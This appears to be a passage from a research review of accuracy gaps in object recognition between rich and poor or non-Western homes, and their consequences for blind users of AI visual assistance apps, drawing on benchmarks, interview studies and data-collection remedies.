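The best evidence that newer models have narrowed the gap is that accuracy in low-income homes rose by almost 10 points from SEERv2 to DINOv3, while accuracy in high-income homes rose by about 4. The gap between Africa and Europe also narrowed because accuracy improved in Africa.

The result looks less encouraging as a ratio of error rates. SEERv2 was wrong about 40.3% of the time in low-income homes and 13.4% in high-income homes, or three times as often in low-income homes. DINOv3 was wrong 30.4% and 9.1% of the time, or 3.3 times as often. Errors fell in both groups, but by a larger proportion in high-income homes.

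The papers' summaries of these gaps can be confusing. *DINOv3* reports a score 23% lower for low-income homes than for high-income homes, a difference of 21.3 percentage points. *DINOv2* reports differences of 31.7% by income and 25.7% between Africa and Europe, but neither figure matches the scores that *DINOv3* lists for the DINOv2 model.

These comparisons don't show why the gap narrowed, because the models differ in size, data and training method. Size is unlikely to be the whole reason. Of the 98 models Richards and colleagues tested, a mid-sized version of DINOv2 had the smallest regional gap on GeoDE, at 2.5 points. They thought its carefully selected training images might be responsible, though the model still had a significant gap on Dollar Street.

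The scores for SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 aren't comparable because the two tests use different groups of homes, lists of objects and ways of counting. DINOv3's 69.6% in low-income homes therefore doesn't mean it is twice as good as a model that scored 34.1% in Wang's study.

### Current chatbots

No public test appears to report accuracy by household income for current GPT, Claude or Gemini models, or for the leading open-weight chatbots. DINOv3, from August 2025, seems to be the newest model of any kind with such results.

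Recent papers do not always test recent models. *STAMP* appeared in September 2026 and includes Dollar Street, but the 27 models tested on it are image classifiers trained on ImageNet, including ResNets. Its results are therefore weak evidence about chatbots.

The 2024 study by Ananthram and colleagues comes closest to the missing test. They found a Western bias in multimodal language models, but they grouped the Dollar Street photographs by region rather than income, and chatbots have changed a great deal since then.

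Older scores are a poor substitute for a new test because they could mislead in either direction. *SigLIP 2* notes that many multimodal language models use an image component like CLIP or SigLIP. If that component turns a bar of soap and a piece of cheese into nearly the same numbers, the language model has little information to tell them apart. The component's weakness at recognizing objects in poor homes could therefore carry over to the language model.

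But the language model also has knowledge that an image classifier lacks. Its training text may have described how families store water or cook without electricity, and it can use the rest of the scene to work out what an unfamiliar object is for. Current chatbots were also trained on much more data than the systems in these studies, and are far better at most image tasks. They may well make fewer mistakes in poor homes than any model with a published score. They have probably improved in rich homes too, though, so the gap may remain.

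One experiment shows how hard it is to predict a chatbot's performance from its image component. Wang and colleagues joined their medium-sized image models to PaliGemma, a model that answers in text, and tested the result on tasks such as answering questions about pictures and reading text in them. When they trained the combined model further but kept the image component fixed, the average score was 73.6 for the version trained on 1 billion pairs, 72.7 for 10 billion and 73.9 for 100 billion. The team saw no consistent gain from the additional data. They didn't break down these scores by income, so we can't tell from them whether poorer homes benefited.

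### Why free text needs a different test

CLIP's answers are easy to mark because it picks a name from a list, but a chatbot writes a sentence that somebody has to judge. For example, a chatbot might describe a jerrycan that a family uses to carry water home as "a yellow plastic container with a handle". The description is accurate, but it leaves out both the object's usual name and its use.

The same problem arises with local names. "A low wooden bed with woven rope" describes a charpai well, and is probably more useful than the name to someone who has never seen one. The description also fits the functional label that Nwatu and colleagues gave to beds. But a family that owns a charpai might still find it odd that the software never uses the word.

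The choice of marking rule can change the size of the gap. Here is an invented example with 100 photographs from rich homes and 100 from poor ones:

| What the answer must contain | Right in rich homes | Right in poor homes | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate description | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| The usual local name | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| What the family uses it for | 85 | 50 | 35 |

All three rows could come from the same set of answers. A company could publish only the first row and say that the gap had almost disappeared, while a critic could cite the third and say that it was as large as ever. A test therefore needs to score description, name and use separately. When scoring use, it also needs to exclude photographs that don't show enough for anyone to tell what the object is for.

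Free-text answers can also make a test too easy. An answer such as "this could be soap, cheese or a candle" contains the right word, but marking it correct allows the chatbot three guesses, while marking it wrong gives an honest statement of doubt the same score as a confident wrong answer.

If a second language model marks the answers, as in the study by Ananthram and colleagues, both models may fail on the same objects. A marking model trained on few examples of charpais may reject "charpai" when the expected answer is "bed". Such errors would lower the score most for homes with objects that are rare in the marking model's training data. People from the places where the photographs were taken could check a sample of its decisions in each income group.

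Dollar Street may no longer be a fair test for chatbots. Its photographs have been online for years with their topics and household incomes, so current models may have been trained on them. Wang and colleagues removed training images that also appeared in any of more than 90 common tests, but outsiders usually cannot check whether a company has done the same. New photographs from a similar range of homes, kept offline until the test, would be more reliable.

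## What do these errors mean for people who use visual assistance apps?

Researchers measure the recognition gap over thousands of photographs, but a blind person using a visual assistance app usually has one object to identify and one answer to rely on. The harm an error does depends on what the person wants to know, whether they notice the error and what they can do about it.

### What the apps do

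Microsoft's phone app Seeing AI reads text aloud, names colours, looks up products by barcode and describes scenes. Envision, TapTapSee and Google's Lookout also recognise objects. Be My Eyes connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video, and its Be My AI feature describes photos automatically. Users can ask Be My AI for more detail, but according to *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), they often have to tell it which details matter.

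Smart glasses do similar jobs and leave the user's hands free. *These smart glasses use smart tech to 'see for you'* (Bhatia, 2025) describes the Ally Solos glasses, which Envision launched with the eyewear brand Solos. The glasses read text, recognise people, signs and objects, and speak through built-in speakers. Medical Dialogues' *AI Smart Eyeglasses Show Promise for People with Low Vision* reports on a pilot study that tested mainstream Ray-Ban Meta glasses for recognising objects, reading and identifying money.

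Several of these apps now run on multimodal language models. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues list Seeing AI, Be My AI and Envision among them in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), and say that the first two use models like OpenAI's GPT-4V. A company can change its app's model at any time, so these details date quickly. Some people use ChatGPT or Gemini directly, including respondents to the survey in *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025).

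Descriptions have become much more accurate. In an earlier study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, which used an older captioning model, only 32% of 316 results matched how a person would describe the scene. In the new study, 20 blind and low-vision people used an app built on GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024, and 91.8% of its first descriptions contained nothing false. The improvement is probably real, even though the studies used different scoring rules and the new app's one-sentence first descriptions left less room for error. But 18 of the 20 participants lived in the United States, so the result doesn't show whether descriptions improved as much in poorer countries.

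### Where people with vision loss live

*Are We There Yet?* (2026), a test of AI models on assistive tasks, cites estimates that 2.2 billion people have a near or distance vision impairment and 43.3 million are blind. *Exploring the Experiences of Individuals Who are Blind or Low-Vision* (2025) cites a figure of 90% for the share of blind people who live in the Global South (broadly, Africa, Latin America and most of Asia). That would put about 39 million blind people in the parts of the world that training data covers least. India alone has about a third of the world's blind and low-vision population, according to the same paper.

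Most of these people may not use visual assistance apps. The apps need a smartphone and often an internet connection. Wearable devices such as OrCam MyEye and Envision Glasses cost over $2,000, according to Naayini, Myakala and colleagues (2025) in *AI-Powered Assistive Technologies for Visual Impairment*. The Global South also has many well-off households. The poorest homes, where recognition is least accurate, probably have few users now, though cheaper phones could change that.

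### Two errors that users noticed

Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, interviewed 26 adults in the United States in September and October 2023. One had low vision and the others were blind, about half of them with some light perception. All 26 used Seeing AI, and seven used Be My AI. Two participants described errors close to what Bennett and Keyes had predicted.

One participant wanted to find products by scanning them at a small shop next to their home that imports Mexican food and drink. For some purchases, such as a soda, they took about six minutes to find the barcode, and Seeing AI then replied that it could not recognise the product. Alharbi and colleagues count this as cross-cultural bias, along with failures on Korean, Khmer and Arabic text. But a barcode scan looks up a number in a product database, so the product was probably missing from the database,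 which a better image model would not fix. The failure wasted the participant's time but did not mislead them, because the app did not name a wrong product.

The other participant, a native Khmer speaker, owned a T-shirt with a picture of an Apsara, a dancer from Cambodian culture, wearing a crown. Seeing AI described the picture as an animal, an image recognition error that was also offensive. The participant caught it because they knew none of their shirts had an animal on it.

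The cause is less certain. Another participant's app called their cat a rattlesnake, even though cats are common in training data. A single T-shirt can't show whether software does worse on Apsara dancers than on other printed figures. Interviews also collect only the errors that people noticed and remembered, so they can't show how often errors happen. Alharbi and colleagues did not report household incomes, and everyone they interviewed lived in a rich country.

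### Errors that go unnoticed

A sighted person can see when a picture of soap is mislabelled "cheese", and a blind person holding the soap would probably notice from its smell and feel. The risk is greater with things that feel alike, such as two cans or two medicine bottles, and with things out of reach. Findlater, Goodman and colleagues argue in *Fairness Issues in AI Systems that Augment Sensory Abilities* (2019) that people who can't judge a system's accuracy may trust it too much, or may ask sighted people to double-check, which makes them somewhat less independent.

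*Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024) measured how often users catch mistakes. Twelve blind and low-vision people tried to identify 15 grocery items at home with an experimental phone app. Some items were easy to confuse, such as Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, or two flavours of the same canned drink. Participants photographed an item, heard the app name it, and said whether they thought the name was right and how sure they were. They went through all the items twice.

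The app named the item correctly 76% of the time. On average, participants caught 49% of its errors. When they accepted a wrong name, they were certain or very certain of their judgement 84% of the time. They did not improve with practice, catching 51% of errors in the first round and 46% in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet eight of the 12 participants said spotting errors was not difficult.

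The app made these errors despite a safeguard. When its confidence was low, it answered "Don't know", and participants took another picture, often after turning the item round. A rule like this stops only uncertain answers. In the invented softmax example above, the model gave "cheese" a probability of 95% for a bar of soap, and few developers would set a threshold high enough to block that answer.

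The 49% may not hold for other objects. Similar cans made errors harder to catch, but participants had heard a list of all 15 items beforehand, which made errors easier to catch. The items were also American groceries. A visitor to an unfamiliar kitchen, without a list, might catch fewer errors.

Survey answers also suggest that users miss errors they cannot see. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,735 American adults who use AI, of whom 1,070 had a disability. Among those who used AI to describe images, 56.3% of disabled people called the descriptions mostly accurate, compared with 46.4% of non-disabled people. For automatic captions of speech, 50.5% of disabled people and 58.5% of non-disabled people said the same. Silverman and colleagues suggest that disabled people can detect errors more easily in captions than in visual descriptions. This may explain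 the results, but only about a third of the disabled participants were blind or had low vision, and the two groups may have used different tools.

In the same survey, 91 disabled people, roughly a fifth of those who used visual description tools, said that a mistake in a description had hurt them or made their lives harder. One person had asked how to use a medicine that came in a tube, and the AI told them to chew four tablets twice a day. Another received wrong information about a tax form. Both were errors in reading documents or labels, and both people caught them in time, but errors that nobody noticed would be missing from the survey.

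When models are more accurate, users can be less likely to suspect the remaining errors. In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 22.2% of the answers to follow-up questions were incorrect. Some gave the wrong cooking time or the wrong dose of a medicine, such as 200 mg instead of 100 mg. Participants still rated the app's trustworthiness 3.76 out of 5 on average, whereas users of the older captioning model had often been sceptical. If an app is less accurate on objects in poorer homes, its users there would hear equally fluent answers and might trust them just as much.

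### How people check an answer

Many blind users check answers by touch and sound. One person whom Alharbi and colleagues interviewed rejected the answers "ice pop" and "ice cream bar" after feeling the package, which held corn on the cob. Another shakes cans to tell beans from corn. These methods depend on having handled similar things before, so they work best at home. Someone who has cooked on the same charcoal stove for years doesn't need a phone to identify it, so many of the errors found in Dollar Street tests do less harm.

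The people India and colleagues interviewed used recognition apps mainly in unfamiliar places, or when they could not or did not want to ask a sighted person. One said that nobody takes a phone into the kitchen, but that she would like an app that could recognise the things in hers. Her remark suggests a problem that error counts do not measure, because people may stop asking about objects that an app rarely gets right.

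Some people check an answer with a second app. One of Alharbi's participants photographed a room with both TapTapSee and Seeing AI. One app identified an object as a clock and the other as a hat, and the participant could not tell which to believe. Agreement between apps isn't strong evidence that an answer is right, because apps that use the same model, or models with similar training data, may make the same mistake. Challenging the answer doesn't always work. Be My AI kept calling one participant's white cane a hiking pole, even after they asked whether it might be a white cane.

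For a local object, a sighted neighbour is probably the best check. Alharbi and colleagues found that people planned to get sighted help when an answer was important, and asked whoever was nearby about everyday matters. Findlater and colleagues count this reliance as a possible loss of independence, but five of the seven participants in India felt self-conscious about using an app around sighted friends and relatives, some of whom saw it as a threat to their closeness. One man who has been cheated in financial transactions uses an app to check groceries and receipts. He doesn't use it in a family friend's shop because it would feel like a breach of trust.

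Alharbi's participants also avoided using the app for tasks where they could not check the answer, such as looking for stains on clothes. This protects them from being misled, but leaves them without the app's help on some of the tasks that most require sight.

### From accuracy to wrong answers

In an invented example, two blind people each ask an app to name 20 objects. The app names 90% of them correctly in one home and 60% in the other. Both people notice half of the wrong answers, roughly as in Hong and Kacorri's experiment, and accept all the right ones.

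| | 90% accuracy | 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 2 | 8 |
| Wrong answers the person notices | 1 | 4 |
| Answers the person accepts | 19 | 16 |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 1 (5%) | 4 (25%) |

The second person ends up believing four false answers, a quarter of all the answers they accept. In reality, someone who hears that many errors might become more suspicious and catch more of them, or give up on the app.

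The gap in this example is wider than in some recent tests. DINOv3 scored 90.9% in high-income homes and 69.6% in low-income ones, which would mean about two wrong answers out of 20 in high-income homes and about six in low-income ones.

Those DINOv3 scores allow five guesses, as accuracy@5 does, so they overstate the accuracy of an app that speaks only one answer. Suppose the right name is among a system's top five answers for 18 of the 20 objects, but comes first for only 12. Its accuracy@5 is 90%, yet the user hears eight wrong names. If the right name tends to rank lower for objects from poorer homes, accuracy@5 also understates the gap between richer and poorer homes. Multimodal language models don't rank five names, so for apps that use them, the share of answers containing a false statement is more informative.

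### Field studies outside rich countries

A study by India and colleagues came closest to testing these apps in daily life in a poorer country. Seven blind or low-vision adults in India used Seeing AI, Lookout or SuperSense for a week and reported on each task. They attempted 67 tasks, such as identifying an object or finding one in a room, and judged 41 of them unsuccessful. The app misidentified the object in 22 of the unsuccessful tasks, gave too little feedback in ten, picked out nearby things but missed the one the person wanted in seven, and gave too vague a description in two.

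The failure rate was high, at 61%, and the picture was often the cause. The team had 33 screenshots from failed tasks, and only 14 were clear and well lit and showed the whole object. In ten of the others, the object was partly or completely out of frame. One woman failed all ten of her tasks and was surprised to learn that in five of them the object was not in the picture at all. Poor framing also lowers models' scores on photographs taken by blind people elsewhere.

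Most of the objects were common ones such as laptops, keys, earphones and water bottles. Participants said the apps were worse at recognising things specific to India, though one praised Lookout for identifying *poha*, a flattened-rice dish. The paper gives no separate failure rate for Indian objects and has no comparison group in a rich country. Participants invented most of the tasks for the study and judged the results themselves, so they may have counted some wrong answers as successes.

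The study provides little evidence about poor households. All seven participants had university degrees, full-time jobs and stable internet access, and India and colleagues describe them as relatively privileged. A related project, *The ORBIT India Dataset* (India, Grayson and colleagues, 2026), included some people with lower incomes. The researchers collected videos that 12 blind or low-vision people in India made of their belongings, including steel drinking glasses, but did not test any model on the videos.

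Other recent work in Asia deals with different problems. *Touvigation* (2026) draws on Mandarin interviews with eight users about unfamiliar indoor spaces. *Advancing Accessibility* (2025) reviews assistive technology in Bangladesh, such as an electronic walking stick. *Are We There Yet?* tests models on Indian banknotes and Hindi menus, which matter in daily life but are not household objects.

None of these studies measures how often an app misnames objects in poorer homes, and none of the fieldwork took place in Africa or Latin America. The harm that Bennett and Keyes predicted therefore remains an inference from benchmarks and interviews. To measure it, researchers could follow blind app users in richer and poorer homes in the same country, have a sighted local person check every answer, and record what each user did after a wrong answer.

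## How do models perform on photographs taken by blind people?

Dollar Street's photographers could check a picture and retake it if the object was out of frame. A blind person often has to guess where to point the camera, so the picture may be blurred or dark, or may miss the object altogether. Several teams tested multimodal language models on such footage in 2026, and even the best models made many mistakes. GPT-5 scored 62.9 out of 100 for answering questions in *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which uses videos filmed mostly by visually impaired people.

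### VizWiz and its pictures

Much of this research goes back to VizWiz, a phone app that let blind people take a photo, ask a question about it aloud and get an answer from sighted people online. Researchers turned these requests into a public dataset of more than 31,000 pictures, each with its question and five captions written by crowd workers.

VizWiz differs from web collections because its users took pictures to find something out, not to share them. Fingers cover labels, flash reflects off packaging, and half of a can may be outside the frame. According to *BLaVe-CoT* (2025), crowd workers found about 28% of the questions difficult to answer. For those questions, the best reply may be that the answer isn't visible, since a model that names something anyway is guessing.

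Blind people also own things that rarely appear in other image collections, such as white canes, Braille note-takers and liquid level indicators, which signal when a cup is nearly full. A model could fail on even a sharp, well-framed picture of one of these objects because its training data contained few examples.

### Tests from 2026

*PAVE* (Li, Liang and colleagues, November 2026) reports the newest test, which has 1,091 questions about videos filmed by blind people, such as what a display shows or how to work an appliance. Twelve open models, most of them small, answered between 27.8% and 54.4% of the questions correctly. After further training on similar videos, the best reached 67.0%.

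The low end of that range is close to what a model can score without the video. When the team removed it, a trained model still answered 27.0% of the questions correctly, partly because many of them have yes-or-no answers.

The videos come from an earlier paper, *EgoBlind* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which collected clips by blind creators on Bilibili and TikTok. In its test, the best model, GPT-4o, answered 59.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 87.4% for people. Li and colleagues rewrote many of the reference answers, so their 67.0% isn't directly comparable with either figure.

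Liu and colleagues also used videos from YouTube, Bilibili and Douyin. Visually impaired people filmed 44 of the 47 hours, and annotators imitating them filmed the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.8 for answering questions, GPT-4o scored 56.6, and the best open model scored 39.5. GPT-5 scored only 28.8 across all tasks, mainly because models did badly at warning people about steps and obstacles without being asked. We can therefore learn little from that overall score about how well models name household objects.

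Liu and colleagues attribute some failures to blur and odd viewpoints. In others, the model interpreted the picture correctly but gave an answer unsuited to a blind person. Someone who wanted help finding an object might be told to "pick it up", with no indication of where it was.

*VisAssist* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how particular faults in a video affect models' answers. Visually impaired volunteers recorded 13,413 short videos, each with a spoken question, and annotators noted whether the answer was visible and, if not, what had gone wrong. The next table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score out of 5 for each kind of video.

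| What the video shows | Score |
|---|---|
| The answer is visible | 3.36 |
| Something covers the answer | 2.95 |
| The answer is too blurred | 2.90 |
| A reflection hides the answer | 2.83 |
| The camera is too close | 2.73 |
| Part of the object is out of frame | 2.72 |
| The camera is too far away | 2.48 |

The groups contain different questions, so the differences in score are not due to filming alone. But scores were lower with every filming fault, and Gao and colleagues found that models often failed to distinguish an answer that was badly filmed from one that was missing from the video. Some models gave confident wrong answers when they should have requested another video.

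In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, GPT-4o made far more mistakes when answering follow-up questions than in its first, general descriptions. It had particular trouble with questions about text and graphics, where 34.6% of its answers contained something false.

OpenAI and Google have since replaced the models in these tests, and no comparable results seem to be public for their successors.

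### When a language model marks the answers

Many of these tests also used language models to score the answers, which makes small differences between systems hard to trust. Liu and colleagues used GPT-5 to compare each answer with a human annotation, including GPT-5's own answers, which scored 4.1 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

*VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of marking by planting known faults in good answers to visually impaired users and asking seven models to identify the type of fault. The models chose from a list of 12 types and had two guesses. GPT-5.4 did best but was right only 52.6% of the time, and the best open model was right 24.6% of the time. Even the strongest models had trouble with answers that left out important visual evidence, an error that a blind user is also unlikely to notice.

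In another test, each model chose between its own answer and the reference answer. GPT-5.4 chose its own in 94.2% of cases, whichever answer came first. Some of those answers may have been better, and marking is easier when the model is given the correct answer. The result doesn't invalidate the other benchmarks, but if the model that did the marking leads by a few points, that is weak evidence that it is the better assistant.

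### CLIP's results in 2023

Earlier research on CLIP avoided this problem because CLIP picks a name from a list. Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, tested 25 versions of the model on four collections. The blind users' images came from VizWiz and ORBIT, a set of videos that blind people made of their belongings, and the web images came from COCO and Open Images. CLIP chose from the same number of names for each collection, so that a shorter list would not make one test easier.

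Average accuracy was 15 percentage points lower on the blind users' images, with gaps ranging from 6.7 points for the best version to 22.8 for the worst. The collections contain different objects, so the 15-point gap reflects both what people photographed and how they photographed it. Further analysis linked errors particularly to blocked views and poor lighting.

Using only ORBIT, the team compared CLIP's performance on objects that help blind people and on ordinary objects that anyone might own. CLIP chose from 20 names each time, so random guessing would be right 5% of the time. In cluttered scenes it recognised 50.9% of the ordinary objects but only 25.8% of those that help blind people. The gap was smaller when the object was alone, although the paper's text gives it as 21 percentage points and its table implies 17. Blind people filmed both groups of objects, so generally poor camera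 work can't easily explain the difference.

Training on more images raised accuracy for both groups but left the gap between them about the same. Massiceti and colleagues looked for a reason in the captions of three web datasets, LAION-400M, LAION-2B and DataComp-1B. They listed 222 names for disability-related objects and 312 for other objects, and counted how often each appeared. In LAION-2B, the calculation was:

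disability-related objects: 70,939 mentions / 222 names ≈ 320 per name

other objects: 1,550,043 mentions / 312 names ≈ 4,970 per name

The second figure is 15.6 times the first. Across the three datasets, the ratio was between about 16 and 17.

The "17 times less often" figure compares the average name on each list, not the average object, so it depends heavily on how the team made the lists. They used 15 names for each kind of disability-related object but only two for each kind of ordinary object. A longer list will include more names that people seldom use. If those numbers held throughout, the lists cover about 15 kinds of disability-related object and 156 kinds of ordinary object. LAION-2B would then have about 4,800 mentions for each kind of disability-related object and 9,900 for each ordinary kind. Disability-related objects are still scarce in the captions, but the ratio per object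 would be about two.

CLIP was also about 7 points less accurate when a description named an object's material, such as "plastic", than when it named the colour. A blind person is more likely to know that a bottle is plastic than that it is yellow, so the more natural description for that person may work less well.

### Culture-related pictures in VizWiz

None of these tests separates Western objects from others. Karamolegkou, Rust and colleagues (2024) began to address this in *Vision-Language Models under Cultural and Inclusive Considerations* by asking 165 people to search VizWiz for pictures related to their own cultural background. The team kept a picture only if at least two people agreed on it, which left 324 pictures from 60 cultures, with 648 captions. More than 96% of the annotators had suggested adding cultural details to the existing captions.

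The team then had 60 people judge captions for 100 of the pictures. They rated captions from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro as accurate more than 90% of the time. Captions from two older open models, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, were wrong more than half the time. The two commercial models recognised many foods and drinks, including kimchi, matcha and the Indian snack *lijjat papad*, but they had more trouble with money and confused Bahraini, Jordanian and Egyptian banknotes. People still preferred the captions that human annotators had written with cultural details.

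A follow-up, *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, surveyed 106 people with varying degrees of visual impairment. Of these, 87% used AI for visual assistance or would consider it, 9% would not, and 4% were unsure. The 87% doesn't measure current use, because it includes people who were only willing to try AI and because all respondents came from an online platform for paid studies. Respondents said that AI struggled with currency, handwriting and multicultural cues, among other things.

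The team also tested small open models on 500 ordinary VizWiz pictures and on the 324 culture-related ones. In a separate test, models answered VizWiz questions in English and 34 other languages. The table gives results for six of the nine models in both tests. The caption columns show scores out of 100, and the question columns show percentage accuracy.

| Model | Captions, ordinary pictures | Captions, cultural pictures | Questions in English | Questions in other languages |
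|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 75.9 | 76.9 | 61.9 | 44.9 |
| Idefics3 | 76.0 | 75.5 | 45.7 | 30.4 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 78.0 | 74.8 | 72.2 | 30.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 72.3 | 52.2 | 54.8 | 40.8 |
| Molmo | 70.9 | 47.4 | 40.2 | 28.6 |
| PaliGemma | 81.0 | 55.0 | 75.6 | 16.9 |

Three of these models lost 20 points or more on the cultural pictures, while Qwen2-VL and Idefics3 hardly changed. PaliGemma had the best score on ordinary pictures, but it was trained on VizWiz data. Every model did worse in languages other than English, though some of that loss is unrelated to vision. PaliGemma and MiniCPM-V often replied in English, and their replies were scored against answers in the language of the question.

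### What the caption score measures

The caption score, RefCLIPScore, uses CLIP to measure how well the model's caption matches the picture and how well it matches the closest human caption. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that falls sharply if either is low.

In an invented example, a caption gets 0.8 on both comparisons, so its score is 0.8. Someone then rewrites the human captions to include cultural details, and the second result drops to 0.4:

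score = 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 0.53

The picture and the model's caption are the same, but the score has fallen from 80 to 53 out of 100, about as much as PaliGemma's did.

The cultural test used different pictures and a different style of human caption, and style alone can change a model's score. In their 2024 study, Karamolegkou and colleagues scored the same models on the same 324 pictures, first against the original captions and then against the cultural ones. On CIDEr, a measure of shared wording, InstructBLIP fell from 77.1 to 60.0 while GPT-4o rose from 66.8 to 99.8. The large drops in the follow-up may therefore partly reflect short, plain captions rather than a failure to recognise what was in the picture.

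A caption can also score well without being useful. One model described a South Korean 500-won coin as an elegant coin with a bird in flight and inscriptions that hint at its cultural significance. This is true, and CLIP may rate it as a good match, but it doesn't tell a blind person how much the coin is worth. When the team read 100 captions from the two best models on the cultural pictures, 31% of Qwen2-VL's and 33% of Idefics3's were accurate but generic in this way. CLIP is also less accurate on blind users' images and on objects from poor homes, so its ratings of captions for either are doubtful.

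### Blind users' pictures of poor and non-Western homes

No published study seems to have measured both difficulties together. The cultural VizWiz pictures come closest, but their labels describe the object and not the home, so a picture labeled as a packet of matcha could come from a kitchen in Ohio. VizWiz also has no income labels, so nobody can use it to compare blind people in richer and poorer households.

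The accuracy lost on poor homes and the accuracy lost on blind people's pictures can't simply be added. Suppose a model names 90% of objects correctly in clear pictures from rich homes, 70% in clear pictures from poor homes, and 75% in blind people's pictures from rich homes. If the losses add up, accuracy on blind people's pictures from poor homes would be 55%. It could be lower, because a model given a blurred picture may default to the objects it was trained on most, which are more often those of rich homes. It could also be higher, because some pictures are so bad that the model fails whether the home is rich or poor, and those failures don't widen the gap between the two.

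Recent video collections include a lot of footage from outside the West. The text in Gao and colleagues' videos is mostly Chinese, and they found that models read non-Latin scripts poorly when the filming was bad. But they had no comparable videos from Western homes, so we can't tell from their scores how much of the difficulty came from the setting.

*Are We There Yet?* has the opposite limitation, because the researchers took the pictures themselves with a head-mounted camera. It tested models on menus in three languages. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, correctly answered 96% of the questions about English menus, 83% about Hindi menus and 93% about Bengali menus, as marked by a language model. These results don't show how well it would read a Hindi menu that a blind diner had photographed.

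## What reduces the failures?

The most direct remedy is to train on photographs of the homes where a system does badly. When Gaviria Rojas and colleagues trained a classifier further on Dollar Street, it became about equally accurate at all four income levels. But someone has to take and label each photograph, so researchers have also tried adapting trained models to new regions, giving them text descriptions of local objects, and letting users train them to recognize their own belongings. An app can also tell the user when it can't identify an object, or pass the question to a person.

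### Collecting new photographs

The Inclusive Images Challenge was a competition to build recognition systems that work in places their training data barely covers. According to *Adapting Convolutional Neural Networks for Geographical Domain Shift* (2019), entrants trained their systems on 1.7 million labelled images with one mix of locations. They could check their progress on about 33,000 images with a different mix, 1,000 of them labelled. The organisers held back a third set with another mix for the final scores, so entrants could not tune their systems to the places in it.

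The competition used the F2 score, which combines precision (the share of a system's labels that are right) with recall (the share of the correct labels that it finds):

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

This formula favours recall. A system with 50% precision and 80% recall scores 0.71, while one with 80% precision and 50% recall scores 0.54, although fewer of its labels are wrong. A winning entry might therefore suit someone searching a photo library better than a blind person who has to rely on each answer.

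Entrants received only 1,000 labelled pictures from outside the original mix, so the competition was a poor test of the value of new photographs. GeoDE, the collection that Ramaswamy and colleagues commissioned by region, provides better evidence. They took 38,353 ImageNet photographs and made a second set of the same size by replacing 29,820 of them with photographs from GeoDE. They then trained the last step of a classifier, which turns visual features into names, on each set.

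Average accuracy on GeoDE's own test photographs rose from 66.9% to 87.8%, and the gap between Africa and Europe fell from 7.2 to 3.3 points. Some of this gain may have come from learning GeoDE's style of photograph, so the team also tested 13 kinds of object from Dollar Street. Average accuracy there rose from 60% to 69%. It improved from 49% to 65% for hand soap and from 36% to 63% for light fixtures, but fell from 76% to 68% for dustbins and from 89% to 85% for stoves. The drop for stoves may be partly because GeoDE counted only electric, gas and induction cookers as stoves.

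The simple average of the 13 scores rises from 67% to 74%, which is less than the rise in the published average, probably because the published average gives more weight to objects with many photographs. The team reports scores by object, not by household income, so the results don't show whether the poorest homes gained most.

GeoDE's photographs cost $1.08 each, so the 29,820 in the training set cost about $32,000. That is roughly $3,600 per point gained on Dollar Street, or 0.3 points per thousand photographs. The price covers contributors' pay, which Ramaswamy and colleagues describe as fair, and the checks by Appen's staff, but not the researchers' time. Contributors gave explicit permission for machine learning use, which collectors of web images rarely ask for. Only 0.78% of the images contained information that could identify someone.

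Photographs from homes like those a model will be tested on may help far more than photographs in general. A model trained on GeoDE needed 3,000 pictures, or about $3,240 worth, to match a model trained on 250 Dollar Street pictures when both were tested on the rest of Dollar Street. Part of the difference may arise because a random sample can put pictures of the same home in both the training and test sets.

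In the opposite comparison, tested on GeoDE, all 4,788 available Dollar Street pictures were less useful than 250 from GeoDE. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that a GeoDE image is more valuable than a Dollar Street one. But the Dollar Street test is more relevant to a developer who wants an app to work in very poor homes, and its results support sending photographers to such homes rather than buying more pictures through an online work platform.

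### Adapting a finished model to a new region

Pictures without labels are much cheaper to gather than labelled ones, and methods called unsupervised domain adaptation are designed to use them. The system learns object names from labelled pictures of one region. It is also trained to represent unlabelled pictures from a second region with patterns of numbers similar to those it uses for the first. If this works, the system can apply the names it learned to objects in the second region.

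*GeoNet* (Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker, 2023) tested eight such methods on photographs from the United States and Asia, covering 600 kinds of object. The table shows how often a classifier's first answer was right on the Asian photographs.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on Asian photographs (%) |
|---|---|
| Labelled American | 37.0 |
| Labelled American and unlabelled Asian, best method | 36.7 |
| Labelled American and unlabelled Asian, worst method | 25.6 |
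| Labelled Asian | 60.4 |

None of the eight methods did better than ignoring the Asian pictures, although the same methods had produced large gains on an older test whose pictures differ mainly in style. Labels did improve accuracy, by 23 points for a classifier trained on 68,722 labelled Asian photographs.

To explain the failure, Kalluri and colleagues split the difference between regions into three parts:

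P(picture, name) = P × P(object's appearance | name) × P(name)

The first term describes where an object usually appears, the second what it looks like and the third how common it is. A change of drawing style affects all pictures in much the same way, but a change of region can alter each term differently for each object. Bottled water looks similar in Asian and American pictures, while candles, brooms and sewing machines differ more. Training that aligns the two sets of pictures as a whole may match Asian oil lamps with American bouquets, a mistake the American-trained classifier already made.

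The formula assumes that, among objects with the same name, background and appearance are unrelated. That may not hold in poor homes, where a family without a bathroom may also own a different kind of toothbrush holder.

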